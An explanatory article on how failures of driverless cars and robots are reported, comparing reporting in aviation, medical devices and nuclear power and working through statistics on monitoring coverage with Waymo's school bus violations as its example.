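Under a California law that took effect on 1 July 2026, police can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer must pass the notice on to the department. The department can therefore learn that a car illegally passed a school bus even if there was no crash, provided that an officer saw it.

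As written, the British law goes further. It makes the company behind a self-driving car responsible for how the car drives, and it treats anything that would be an offence by a human driver as an infraction by the vehicle, even if no one is hurt. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than assign blame, and makes it an offence for companies to withhold certain safety information. The government plans pilot passenger services from 2026 and full implementation in the second half of 2027, so the full monitoring system has no track record yet.

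EU and UN rules treat recording a failure and reporting it as separate steps. A car approved under UN Regulation 157 has to log when its automated driving system switches on, when it prompts the driver to take over and when it has a severe failure. The log may help investigators after a crash, but it stays in the car until someone retrieves it, and it omits any failure the system did not detect.

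Regulation 171, which the US car industry cites, requires manufacturers to tell the approval authority about safety-critical occurrences "as soon as practical". This is less definite than a five-day deadline, and the duty again covers only occurrences that the manufacturer becomes aware of.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems would require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report what they find. A UN working group backed the draft in January 2026, and the forum that adopts vehicle rules was due to vote on it in June. New UN regulations come into force at least six months after countries receive them, so on that timetable this one could not apply before early 2027.

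### Drones, warehouse robots and humanoids

Outside road traffic, whether a failure must be reported depends more on where the machine is and whom it hurts than on how it works. Surgical robots fall under medical device reporting, but most other robots have no reporting system of their own.

Under the main US rule for commercial drones, the pilot responsible for a small drone must tell the Federal Aviation Administration within ten days if a flight seriously injures someone, knocks someone unconscious or does more than $500 of damage to anything other than the drone. A death or serious injury also requires immediate notice to the National Transportation Safety Board. The commercial rule requires no report if a drone loses its radio link, drifts over a playground and lands without causing injury or damage. Companies that deliver parcels under an air carrier certificate can have further reporting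 duties.

US warehouse employers must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration within eight hours if a worker dies in an accident at work, and within 24 hours if one loses an eye, suffers an amputation or is admitted to hospital. The same rule applies to accidents with robot arms and forklifts. It does not require the robot's manufacturer to report anything, so two warehouses could each report a crushed hand without anyone connecting the injuries to the same software. Employers also don't have to report failures that injure no one, such as a robot arm swinging through an empty walkway.

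These rules mostly don't cover pavement delivery robots. NHTSA's order applies to vehicles made primarily for public roads, which seems to exclude robots built for pavements. If a driverless taxi hit one, the taxi company would have to report the crash, but the robot company probably would not. Some cities require incident reports as a condition of a permit, so a robot company's duty to report can depend on the city.

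No US federal reporting rule is specific to humanoid robots. If a robot works in a factory, the employer's duty to report injuries applies. A robot sold for use at home is a consumer product, and its manufacturer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the robot has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. This duty applies even if no one has been injured, but it depends on someone at the company recognising a pattern in the failures. Waymo took at least a month to recognise one, even though its fleet sent it data every day.

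The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, will require software that performs safety functions to record data about its safety decisions. Manufacturers must keep the data for a year and give it to the authorities on request. This should make some failures of industrial robots easier to reconstruct, but only if the authorities have a reason to request the data.

The delivery robot with the damp sensor stopped too close to people and objects 560 times in two weeks. None of these US federal rules would clearly have required its owner to report any of those stops.

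## What has failure reporting in aviation, medicine and nuclear power shown?

Aviation, medicine and nuclear power all collect reports of failures that hurt no one, comparable to the delivery robot's 560 close stops. Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence, medical device makers must report dangerous malfunctions, and nuclear plants must report most unplanned starts of their emergency systems. Researchers have compared some of these reports with independent records, which provides evidence of what the reports leave out.

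### Confidential reports from pilots

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected reports on US aviation since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report any event they think compromised safety, whether they caused it or saw it. The FAA, which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes identifying details before publishing a report.

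People who file reports also get limited protection from penalties. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can avoid FAA enforcement by filing within 10 days and meeting some other conditions, according to Plane & Pilot's *True Confessions*. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A pilot therefore has the most to gain from filing when someone else probably noticed the mistake, such as a controller who saw the aircraft leave its assigned altitude.

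By October 2021, ASRS had received more than 1.8 million reports and was getting about 100,000 a year, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* by its director, Hooey (2021). One good report can reveal a confusing runway sign. But NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and it warns users not to infer from their number how common a problem is. Nobody knows what share of events people report, and that share can change. If reports of runway confusion rise from 40 to 80 in a year, the confusion may have doubled, or a safety bulletin may have prompted more pilots to write in. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an article on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, notes that people often treat the counts as valid statistics anyway.

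NASA once tried to measure event rates by surveying pilots instead of waiting for them to write in, which removed one bias but still relied on pilots' memories. In data that the National Academies reviewed, 240 pilots reported landing while another aircraft was on the same runway, 928 times in all. About 20 pilots accounted for 497 of those landings, and the largest answers were mostly round numbers such as 10, 50 and 100, which suggests that pilots were guessing. According to a review covered in *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009), the survey should not be used to measure rates or trends.

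### Collision alerts that pilots did not report

Pilots' reports of collision alerts can be compared directly with automatic records. Most airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the pilot to climb, descend or level off if a collision seems possible. The aircraft also transmits this instruction to radar stations on the ground, so a record exists even if the pilot never reports the alert.

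International rules require pilots to tell the controller when a collision-avoidance alert makes them depart from their clearance. Studies from 2009 found that pilots reported only 48% of climb or descend alerts by radio, according to SKYbrary's *RA Downlink*. Some pilots may have been too busy to radio during the event and may have filed a written report later. But a controller who relied on the radio would have missed about half of these alerts.

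Radar can also show whether pilots obeyed collision-avoidance alerts. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) examined 1,373 alerts from more than nine million flight hours over Europe. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* gives the results of an earlier survey that asked 3,800 pilots about their own alerts.

| Source | Alerts not followed |
|---|---|
| Radar, 8 seconds after the alert | 58% |
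| Radar, 12 seconds after the alert | 34% |
| Pilots' own accounts | about 11% |

Much of this gap comes from definitions. The radar study counted an alert as "not followed" if the response was too weak after eight seconds, but a pilot who was still levelling off then would probably remember having obeyed. The radar data were also up to three seconds old and gave only approximate climb rates. But in 18% of the alerts that lasted more than 12 seconds, the aircraft was moving vertically in the wrong direction at 12 seconds. That alone is more than the 11% in the pilots' accounts, and slow responses don't explain it well.

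Drozdowski and Michalski could not establish whether the wrong responses made flying less safe. Many alerts occur when two aircraft are approaching their correct altitudes quickly and would have levelled off anyway. After comments on the study, EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation that ran it, began adding another method of assessment to it.

Automatic records can also mislead. Louyot (2009), in *Analysis of RA Downlink data*, collected more than 350,000 alert messages from six radars and found that 96% were empty. The valid messages came from 880 encounters. Of these, 7% involved "ghost" aircraft, which included simulated threats and transponder tests on the ground, and another 16% were intentional, such as fighters intercepting a civilian aircraft. Simulations and an expert's review were needed to identify the real conflicts, so a raw count of messages would have badly misstated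 their number.

Reports of hard landings can also disappear after the crew has made them. *Value of an Overload Indication System Assessed Through Analysis of Aviation Occurrences* estimated from video measurements that 455 to 848 narrow-body aircraft per million departures touch down faster than 10 feet (3 metres) per second. Crews declared hard landings even more often, but the records of aviation authorities and landing gear manufacturers contained far fewer. Crews probably declare some landings that only felt hard, so the difference between declarations and records doesn't measure how many reports went missing.

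### Flight data monitoring

Airlines can detect problems without relying on crew reports by using flight data monitoring. Software searches the recordings of routine flights for events the airline has defined in advance, such as an approach above a set speed. International standards require this monitoring for aeroplanes heavier than 27 tonnes. EOFDM's *Breaking the Silos* (2024), a guide by a forum of European aircraft operators, describes the use of the data as "proactive and non-punitive", although gross negligence and wilful violations can still lead to punishment.

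According to the guide, airlines still need pilots' reports because flight data can show at best what happened, not why. If a recorder shows that an aircraft touched down too far along the runway, only the crew might know that they were avoiding a flock of birds. After a near miss with another aircraft, one aircraft's data may not even show what happened. Some airlines nevertheless kept their flight data analysts separate from the staff who handled safety reports.

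Pilots and airlines cooperate partly because the data stay inside the company, but this limits what outsiders learn. Drozdowski and Michalski note that airlines regularly check how their crews respond to collision alerts but typically don't share the results, which is one reason the researchers had to use radar.

### Medical device reports

In the United States, reports about medical devices go into MAUDE, a public database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions within 30 days of learning of them, or within five working days if the public needs urgent protection. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. More than 95% of reports come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

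A malfunction qualifies for reporting if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. This threshold is much lower than the one in the US crash reporting order for automated vehicles, which requires an impact. A similar rule for cars would probably have covered a driverless car that passed a school bus during loading without hitting anyone.

But the manufacturer can report only what it hears about, and that depends largely on hospital staff, who gain little from reporting. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered a harmful event involving a device and about 17% had ever reported one. The figures come from different sets of surveys with widely varying results, so they can't be combined into a reporting rate, but they suggest that many professionals who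 see such events never report any.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has traced cases of patient harm, most of which may not have involved a device. Its reviewers found the cases in Medicare patients' records, then asked the hospitals what had become of each case. HHS OIG reports the results in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* and *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the sample size.

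| Stage | Events |
|---|---|
| Harm events that hospitals answered questions about | 266 |
| Known to be in the hospital's own reporting systems | 94 |
| Of these, events that the hospital had to report to a government body | 15 |
| Of these, events that it did report | 5 |

Hospitals broke the rules in 10 of the 15 cases, but their systems had already missed far more events. Staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, and recording was not standard practice for another 18%. An earlier review, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that the systems had captured only an estimated 14% of harm events.

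Reports that do reach the FDA may arrive late. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, compared the date when the manufacturer learned of each event with the date when the FDA received the report. Their study covered 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022:

- 71% arrived within 30 days.
- 4.5% arrived after 31 to 180 days.
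- 9.1% arrived after more than 180 days.
- The rest had missing or invalid dates.

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* counts over 1.2 million reports as having missed the deadline. Of these, 685,094 had missing or invalid dates, so only about 600,000 are known to have been late. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that most companies can meet the deadline. The study could not measure how long manufacturers took to learn of the events.

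Regulators can miss a pattern of failures when a manufacturer reports them late. Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. Journalists found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA, according to MedTech Dive.

### Surgical robots

Surgical robots are the machines in MAUDE that most resemble the robots discussed earlier, although a surgeon controls their movements. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues wrote software to search 2.9 million records from 2000 to 2013 and interpret the written descriptions, then checked its results by hand. They found 10,624 reports involving robotic surgery, including 8,061 malfunctions (75.9%), 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period.

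MAUDE contained reports of malfunctions in 0.46% of operations. In studies by individual hospitals, the average was 3%, more than six times as high. This gap is not a reliable measure of how many malfunctions MAUDE missed, because the hospital figures ranged from 0.4% to 8% and may include minor faults that nobody had to report. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies*, a more recent hospital study of a different robot, recorded malfunctions in 3.4% of 295 operations, close to the earlier average.

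From 2006 to 2013, the number of reports per year also grew about 32-fold, while the number of operations grew tenfold. The rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed roughly constant from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations, so the rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean that the robots became less reliable. The manufacturer changed its reporting practices in 2012, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that both led to more reports.

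Only 5% of the reports described a system error, which the robot's own safety checks detect. In 14.7%, broken or burnt pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and in 10.5%, instruments sparked or their protective covers burned. Surgeons and nurses could see these failures whether or not the robot detected them, but a robot operating alone would have needed a sensor for each type of failure.

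The reports are a poor guide to causes, with no usable explanation for 31% of the deaths up to 2012. Injuries were also misfiled, with 160 recorded as malfunctions or "other". Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds.

Newer analyses add detail but still lack the failures that went unreported. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 events from 2017 to 2021, 56% of them hardware failures during surgery. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* found that the types of failure differed between makes of robot, but the largest group had only 46 reports.

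*Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* (2024) used 4,568 MAUDE reports from 2013 to 2023, and 46% of them described harm to patients, compared with 14% in the older study. The newer dataset must be a selection, because Alemzadeh and colleagues counted more than 5,000 reports for 2013 alone, so its share of harmful events is weak evidence of how safe the robots are.

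*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 MAUDE reports on medical devices that use machine learning. None gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date. Fewer than five products accounted for more than 98% of the reports, possibly because their manufacturers were the most diligent about reporting.

Some failures of a learned model can't appear in a report about one patient. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because some patients with an 80% chance will be healthy. The failure becomes visible only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the outcomes, and MAUDE has no category for it. A driverless car that slightly overestimates the chance that pedestrians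 will wait could fail in the same way.

### Nuclear plants and near misses

US nuclear plants must report many failures long before anyone is in danger. They must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one, four or eight hours of the most urgent events, and have 60 days to file a written licensee event report. The rules cover automatic reactor shutdowns, most unplanned starts of emergency systems and any condition that could have prevented a safety system from working. They also cover some faults that engineers discover late. For example, a plant must report that a backup pump was broken for longer than the plant's licence allows, even if nobody needed the pump.

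The 60-day deadline runs from discovery, so it doesn't limit how long a fault can go undetected. But once staff knew of an event, a plant would find it hard to conceal, because NRC inspectors work permanently at every site and can read the control room's records. The NRC publishes the written report, which must give the cause, the planned corrections and any similar earlier events at the plant.

The NRC then searches the reports for precursors, meaning events that could have led to damage to the reactor core if more had gone wrong. Analysts take the failures that happened as given and assign normal probabilities to the rest. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The other works, so nothing happens. If it would have failed 2% of the time, and staff would then have failed to restore power in time in 5% of cases, the probability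 of core damage was

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts an event as a precursor if the probability that it would have led to core damage was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000. This probability measures how close a harmless event came to disaster. But the estimate depends on knowing how the failures are related. For example, if contaminated fuel stopped one generator and a second used the same fuel, the second's chance of failing might be 50% instead of 2%, which would raise the probability of core damage to 1 in 40.

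The NRC started this programme after the accident at Three Mile Island. A precursor to that accident occurred on 24 September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Cooling water escaped, but the instruments seemed to show that the system had plenty, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. They recognised the problem after about 20 minutes and closed another valve to stop the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and was not damaged.

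Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open on a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators made the same mistake. This time the reactor had been running at nearly full power, the leak continued for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

The NRC and Babcock & Wilcox both investigated the Davis-Besse failure. In February 1978, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in a memo that operators at other plants could make the same mistake and proposed new instructions for them. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island found in 1979 that another department had questions about the proposal, nobody resolved them, and the instructions had not gone out by the time of the accident. After the accident, the industry founded an institute to pass lessons between plants.

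### The General Motors ignition switch

Evidence of a deadly fault in some small General Motors cars was spread across several of the company's departments for about nine years. The ignition switch turned too easily, so a knee or a heavy key ring could move the key out of the "run" position. This shut off the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom the company's board hired to investigate, reconstructed the history in 2014.

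| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2002 | An engineer approves the switch although it turns more easily than the specification allows. |
| Late 2004 to 2005 | The company receives reports of cars stalling while moving. Engineers consider fixes, and managers reject them over cost and time. |
| July 2005 | A 16-year-old driver dies in Maryland in a Chevrolet Cobalt whose airbag did not inflate. |
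| December 2005 | A bulletin tells dealers to advise customers who complain to take heavy items off their key rings. |
| April 2006 | The same engineer approves a stiffer switch but leaves the part number unchanged. |
| February 2007 | A Wisconsin state trooper's crash report links the position of the key to airbags that did not inflate. |
| November 2007 | NHTSA considers a proposal to investigate airbag failures in these cars and decides against it. |
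| 2011 | General Motors opens a formal investigation into the airbag failures. |
| April 2013 | An expert working for a dead driver's family compares old and new switches and shows that they differ. |
| February 2014 | The company begins a recall that grows to 2.6 million cars. |

The engineers who dealt with the stalling classed it as a customer convenience issue because they did not realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags. The staff who studied the airbags did not know about the switch. Meanwhile, company lawyers were settling claims over crashes in which airbags had failed. The trooper had linked the switch to the airbag failures in 2007, but General Motors and NHTSA did not act on his report, which they both had.

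The unchanged part number made the cause harder to find. Investigators noticed that the airbag failures stopped with cars from the 2008 model year, but the company's records showed no change to the switch. A fleet operator would face the same problem if an engineer changed the software without changing its version number, because the operator would not know when the change happened and so could not compare failure rates before and after it.

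A compensation fund later accepted 124 claims for deaths. In 2015, the company agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case that included a charge of concealing the defect from NHTSA.

### Can driverless cars copy aviation's model?

People who want better reporting on driverless cars often point to aviation. Flight data monitoring is the easiest part to copy, and companies such as Waymo already do something similar when they search their recordings for set types of event. Confidential reporting is harder to copy because it solves a problem that driverless cars mostly don't have. A pilot may be the only person who knows about a mistake and can lose a licence over it, so the FAA offers protection in exchange for the information. A driverless car records its mistakes automatically, whether or not anyone is offered protection.

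The company that owns the recording does have something to lose. After its San Francisco crash, Cruise knew within hours that its car had dragged a pedestrian, but left this out of its reports to the regulator. Giving companies the same immunity as pilots would be risky, because the FAA protects people who break a rule by accident, whereas a company that knows about a fault and keeps its cars on the road does so deliberately. A narrower bargain might work. A company that promptly reported a harmless failure would not be fined for it, but would lose this protection if it hid information or left the fault uncorrected.

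Individual employees still need the kind of protection pilots have when they report failures. Remote assistants, technicians, test drivers and engineers see things that can't be understood from the logs. For example, the records from Austin show that a remote assistant gave the wrong answer about a school bus, but not why. An assistant who could write in confidence to a body outside the company might explain that the video was unclear or that the response-time targets were too strict. NASA already accepts confidential reports from drone operators.

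Automatic flags are also less reliable for cars than for aircraft. An aircraft's speed and rate of descent are simple to measure, and an airline can set a limit for each. But a flag for illegally passing a school bus generally depends on the car's own perception, which may be what failed. The collision alert study avoided a similar problem because ground radar independently recorded the pilots' responses, much as cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo's cars.

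Driverless car companies also learn less easily from each other than airlines do. Many airlines fly the same types of aircraft, so a fault that one airline finds may concern all of them. Driverless car companies write their own software and change it often, so Waymo's correction for school buses would be of little use to Zoox. But a description of the situation that exposed the fault would be useful, and sharing it would reveal little about anyone's software. Any company could test its cars against a school bus with its stop arm out, a flooded road or a citywide traffic signal outage.

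Nuclear plants must report when their safety systems act, not only when they fail, a requirement that aviation's voluntary reporting lacks. A similar rule for driverless cars would require a report every time a fallback system took over. The difficulty is the number of reports. The NRC receives at most a few hundred event reports a year, from fewer than a hundred reactors. If a fleet drove two million miles a week and its fallback took over once every 10,000 miles, it would produce 200 reports a week. A regulator could handle that many only as structured data, with a written account for the most serious cases.

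Precursor analysis could help select those cases. Suppose a child steps into the path of a car in 1 of every 50 illegal passes of a school bus, and the car would fail to stop for the child 1 time in 200. Each pass then carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a child. A stop that blocks an empty street might carry a risk of harm a thousand times lower, but a regulator that counted only crashes would record neither event. The 1 in 200 figure would have to come from cars that had already misjudged a bus, because whatever hid the stop arm might also hide the child, and the car would then fail to stop far more often than in ordinary traffic.

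## How do failure rates and monitoring coverage change the conclusions?

Even a regulator that collected reports of harmless failures could count only those that somebody had recorded. On average,

recorded failures = exposure × failure rate × coverage.

Exposure is the amount of activity in which the failure could have happened, such as miles driven or school buses encountered. If a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and fails twice per million miles, and its operator recognises a quarter of the failures, the operator will record one a week on average (2 × 2 × 0.25). The count is the product of the exposure, the failure rate and the share of failures recognised, so nobody can work out the failure rate from it without knowing the other two.

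### Why a count can double

| | Million miles per week | Failures per million miles | Coverage | Recorded failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 2 | 25% | 1 |
| More driving | 4 | 2 | 25% | 2 |
| Worse software | 2 | 4 | 25% | 2 |
| Better monitoring | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| More driving, better software and better monitoring | 4 | 1 | 50% | 2 |

In the last row, the count has doubled even though the software fails half as often per mile.

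Real fleets can grow this fast. Waymo was driving about 2 million miles a week in October 2025 and later reported more than 4 million. It grew faster in Austin, where it had driven a total of 3.22 million miles by June 2025, according to EVMagz, and 21.06 million a year later, according to Waymo. It therefore drove more than five times as far there in those twelve months as in all the time before.

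Reporting rules can change a count too. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many of the most minor crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined 736 Level 4 vehicle crashes from before the change and judged 78% too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. If many such crashes now go unreported, the federal count could fall sharply without improvement in driving.

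Dividing failures by miles driven helps only if both come from the same fleet. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares autonomous vehicle incidents with the miles companies reported to California. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the number per million miles declined gradually, although chance could easily explain either trend. But the incidents came from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California, so the rate is unreliable.

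### The wait for the first record

Suppose a fault makes a fleet's cars fail once every 5 million miles. If the fleet drives 2 million miles a week, it has 0.4 failures a week on average. With 10% coverage, the operator records 0.04 failures a week, so the first record takes an average of 1 / 0.04 = 25 weeks. With 90% coverage, it takes 1 / 0.36, or just under 3 weeks.

The actual wait varies a lot around these averages. With 10% coverage, the wait for a record is less than about 17 weeks half the time, but longer than 75 weeks one time in twenty.

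The number of failures that nobody sees in the meantime depends only on coverage. If each failure has a probability c of entering the record, it takes 1/c failures on average to produce one record, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. The last of these failures is the recorded one, which leaves

unseen failures before the first record = 1/c − 1 = (1 − c)/c.

On average, nine failures go unseen before the first is detected at 10% coverage, one at 50% and about 0.1 at 90%. These numbers don't depend on the failure rate, although a rarer fault takes longer to detect. Doubling the fleet's mileage would halve the time to detection but leave the number of unseen failures unchanged, whereas better coverage reduces both.

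### From one filmed bus to earlier ones

In October 2025, NHTSA concluded that earlier school bus events similar to one caught on film were very likely. It based this on the filmed event, its communication with Waymo and the fleet's mileage.

The formula supports that judgement. The probability that the first recorded failure was the first to occur is c, so the probability of at least one earlier failure is 1 − c. The public sees a pass only if somebody films the car and sends the video to a newsroom. If one pass in twenty reached the news, c is 0.05, so there was a 95% chance of a pass before the first reported one, and the average number of earlier passes was 19.

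A fleet that drove a long way before its first recorded failure had more opportunities for unseen ones, but the long wait also suggests that the failure was rare. If nothing else is known about the failure rate, these effects roughly cancel out, so mileage adds little and the estimate of unseen failures depends mainly on monitoring coverage. Waymo's mileage is even weaker evidence because most of it came before the August 2025 software release that introduced the fault behind its later recall.

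School districts in Austin and Atlanta later counted many similar events, but their totals alone don't show how many happened before the filmed one.

### What silence proves

If a fleet should produce m records on average over some period, the probability that it produces none is e to the power −m. For m = 3, that is 5%. This gives statisticians the rule of three. After a period with no recorded failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

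3 / (exposure × coverage).

After ten million miles without a recorded failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3 per million miles if monitoring coverage is complete, but 3 per million miles if coverage is 10%. If coverage is unknown, the lack of recorded failures doesn't set an upper limit.

Even with good monitoring coverage, a record with no rare events is weak evidence that their rate is low. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit is 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were in about 0.022 per million miles, so Waymo's true rate could have been almost three times theirs. A fleet with the human rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

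It takes about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to bring the upper limit on the fatal crash rate down to the human rate, or about 215 million miles if there is one fatal crash. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but says this is still too few to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes.

### Testing a fix

In November 2025, Austin ISD (2025) put Waymo's violations around its school buses at 1.5 a week. Suppose the cameras record none in the four weeks after a fix. The old rate would have produced six on average, and half that rate would have produced three. By the rule of three, four weeks without a recorded violation therefore support the conclusion that the rate has at least halved. Supporting a cut of at least 90% would take 20 weeks without one (3 / 0.15).

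The four weeks without records count only if buses were running and cameras were working. If two of those weeks fall in the school holidays, when the buses don't run, we would expect only three records at the old rate, so having none is barely enough to conclude that anything has changed. If half the cameras had also failed, we would expect 1.5 records, and a fleet that hadn't improved would have none 22% of the time.

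A company could also choose a quiet period and cite it as a sign of improvement. At 1.5 violations a week, a 40-week school year contains about 60 gaps between violations, and about three of them will last two weeks or more by chance.

Waymo finished installing its fix in Austin on 17 November 2025, and at least five more violations followed by 14 January. If holidays took up three of those eight weeks, the rate before the fix would have produced about eight violations, and five or fewer would occur about 19% of the time. Half that rate would have produced four, and five or more would occur 37% of the time. The count is therefore consistent with either no improvement or a halved rate. One of the five violations also had a different cause, a wrong answer from the remote assistant.

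In November 2026, Waymo said it had received no citations since March, The Straits Times reported. About 31 weeks passed between the end of March and NHTSA's recall query on 6 November. If the summer holidays took up 11 of them, 20 school weeks remain. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, Austin alone would have produced 30 violations in that time, so the absence of citations would put the new rate there below 0.15 a week, a cut of at least 90%. If the fleet had grown, the improvement per school bus encountered would be even larger.

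That would be strong evidence, provided the path from violation to citation stayed the same. According to FOX 7 Austin, software picks out possible violations from the bus cameras, staff at the camera company filter them, and the school district's police decide which deserve a citation. If each step lets through 90% of real violations, 73% end in a citation. A constant loss like this doesn't distort a comparison of before and after, because the 1.5 a week went through the same steps, but a change in the filtering or in how the district deals with Waymo could distort it.

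The claim is also compatible with NHTSA's finding that most of the reported incidents came after the fix, because those incidents could all have happened between November and March. NHTSA gives no dates for them.

### Estimating coverage from two sets of records

An operator can estimate how many failures it missed by comparing two sets of records. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. They catch and tag some animals, release them, then catch a second group. The share of the second group that has tags is an estimate of the share of the whole population that was caught the first time.

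Suppose a company's own monitoring detects 40 illegal passes of school buses in a city, and the cameras on the buses detect 30, including 20 that the company also detected.

| | Cameras recorded it | Cameras missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Company recorded it | 20 | 20 |
| Company missed it | 10 | unknown |

The company found 20 of the cameras' 30 passes, so its coverage is about 67%. If its 40 records are 67% of the total, there were 60 passes. In general,

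estimated total = records in set A × records in set B / records in both.

Together the two sources recorded 50 different passes, so about 10 escaped both.

According to a review by Hook and Regal, cited in *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), the two assumptions that fail most often are that the sources are independent and that every case is equally easy to catch. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) also warns that independence is often questionable and that a wrong assumption about it can bias the total.

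Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 passes, half in good light and half against a low sun. Each source records 80% of the passes in good light and 20% of the rest. The sources then have 50 records each, with 34 in common (32 in good light and 2 against the sun). The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 passes, instead of 100. It also overstates each source's coverage, at 68% instead of 50%. Another hundred passes in places where neither source could record anything would leave the estimate at 74.

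Too little overlap makes the estimate too high. *A new integrated likelihood for estimating population size in dependent dual-record system* (2019) discusses children seriously injured on the roads of Northumbria, England. Few of them appeared in both the police and hospital records, and the simple formula greatly overestimated the total. Poor matching of records can also inflate the estimate. If 5 of the 20 matches in the table are missed because the clocks disagree, the estimate rises from 60 to 80.

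The public record of Waymo's school bus fault contains only parts of such a table. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault, but nobody outside the company knows how many of these its monitoring had already found. Its coverage of cited violations would be 75% if it had found nine and 25% if it had found three. A full answer to the information request from NHTSA (2025) would supply that number.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) analyses how two inspectors who check the same items can provide the two sets of records. A company could have two teams search the same recordings separately, but both teams would still miss anything that the car's sensors failed to capture.

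A company with only one source can check a sample of what that source did not flag. *Counting the Uncounted* does this with police crash reports. A fleet that meets 4,000 stopped school buses a week could have people watch 1,000 encounters in which the software found nothing wrong. If they found no violations, the software could still, by the rule of three, be missing up to 3 per thousand encounters, or 12 a week. The reviewers would have to watch many thousands of encounters to conclude that the software misses almost nothing.

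### Comparing crashes with human drivers

Comparisons with human drivers apply the same equation to each group. For crashes, exposure is fairly well known, at least for Waymo, which publishes its mileage. Coverage is the bigger problem, because a driverless fleet has to report scrapes that people often don't report. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that drivers in minor collisions want to avoid higher insurance premiums.

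Police records omit even serious road injuries. *Counting the Uncounted* cites a study which found that police in Scotland never recorded 45% of the road casualties admitted to hospital.

For minor crashes, the correction for unreported crashes can be larger than any difference in driving. Waymo, citing an NHTSA study, puts the share of damage-only crashes that people don't report at 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. Correcting for those shares means multiplying the police count by 2.5 or 3.3. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (Morando, 2025) estimates that 77% of damage-only rear-end crashes go unreported, which would mean a multiplier of 4.3.

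Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) avoided such a correction by reading the companies' descriptions and keeping only the crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Of the 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in the sample, 64 met this test.

| | Crashes per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All 372 Waymo crashes | 7.4 | 83% higher |
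| The 64 that people might have reported | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Human drivers, police-reported crashes | 4.06 | |

The same cars on the same roads look far worse than people or far better, depending on whether the two counts have similar coverage.

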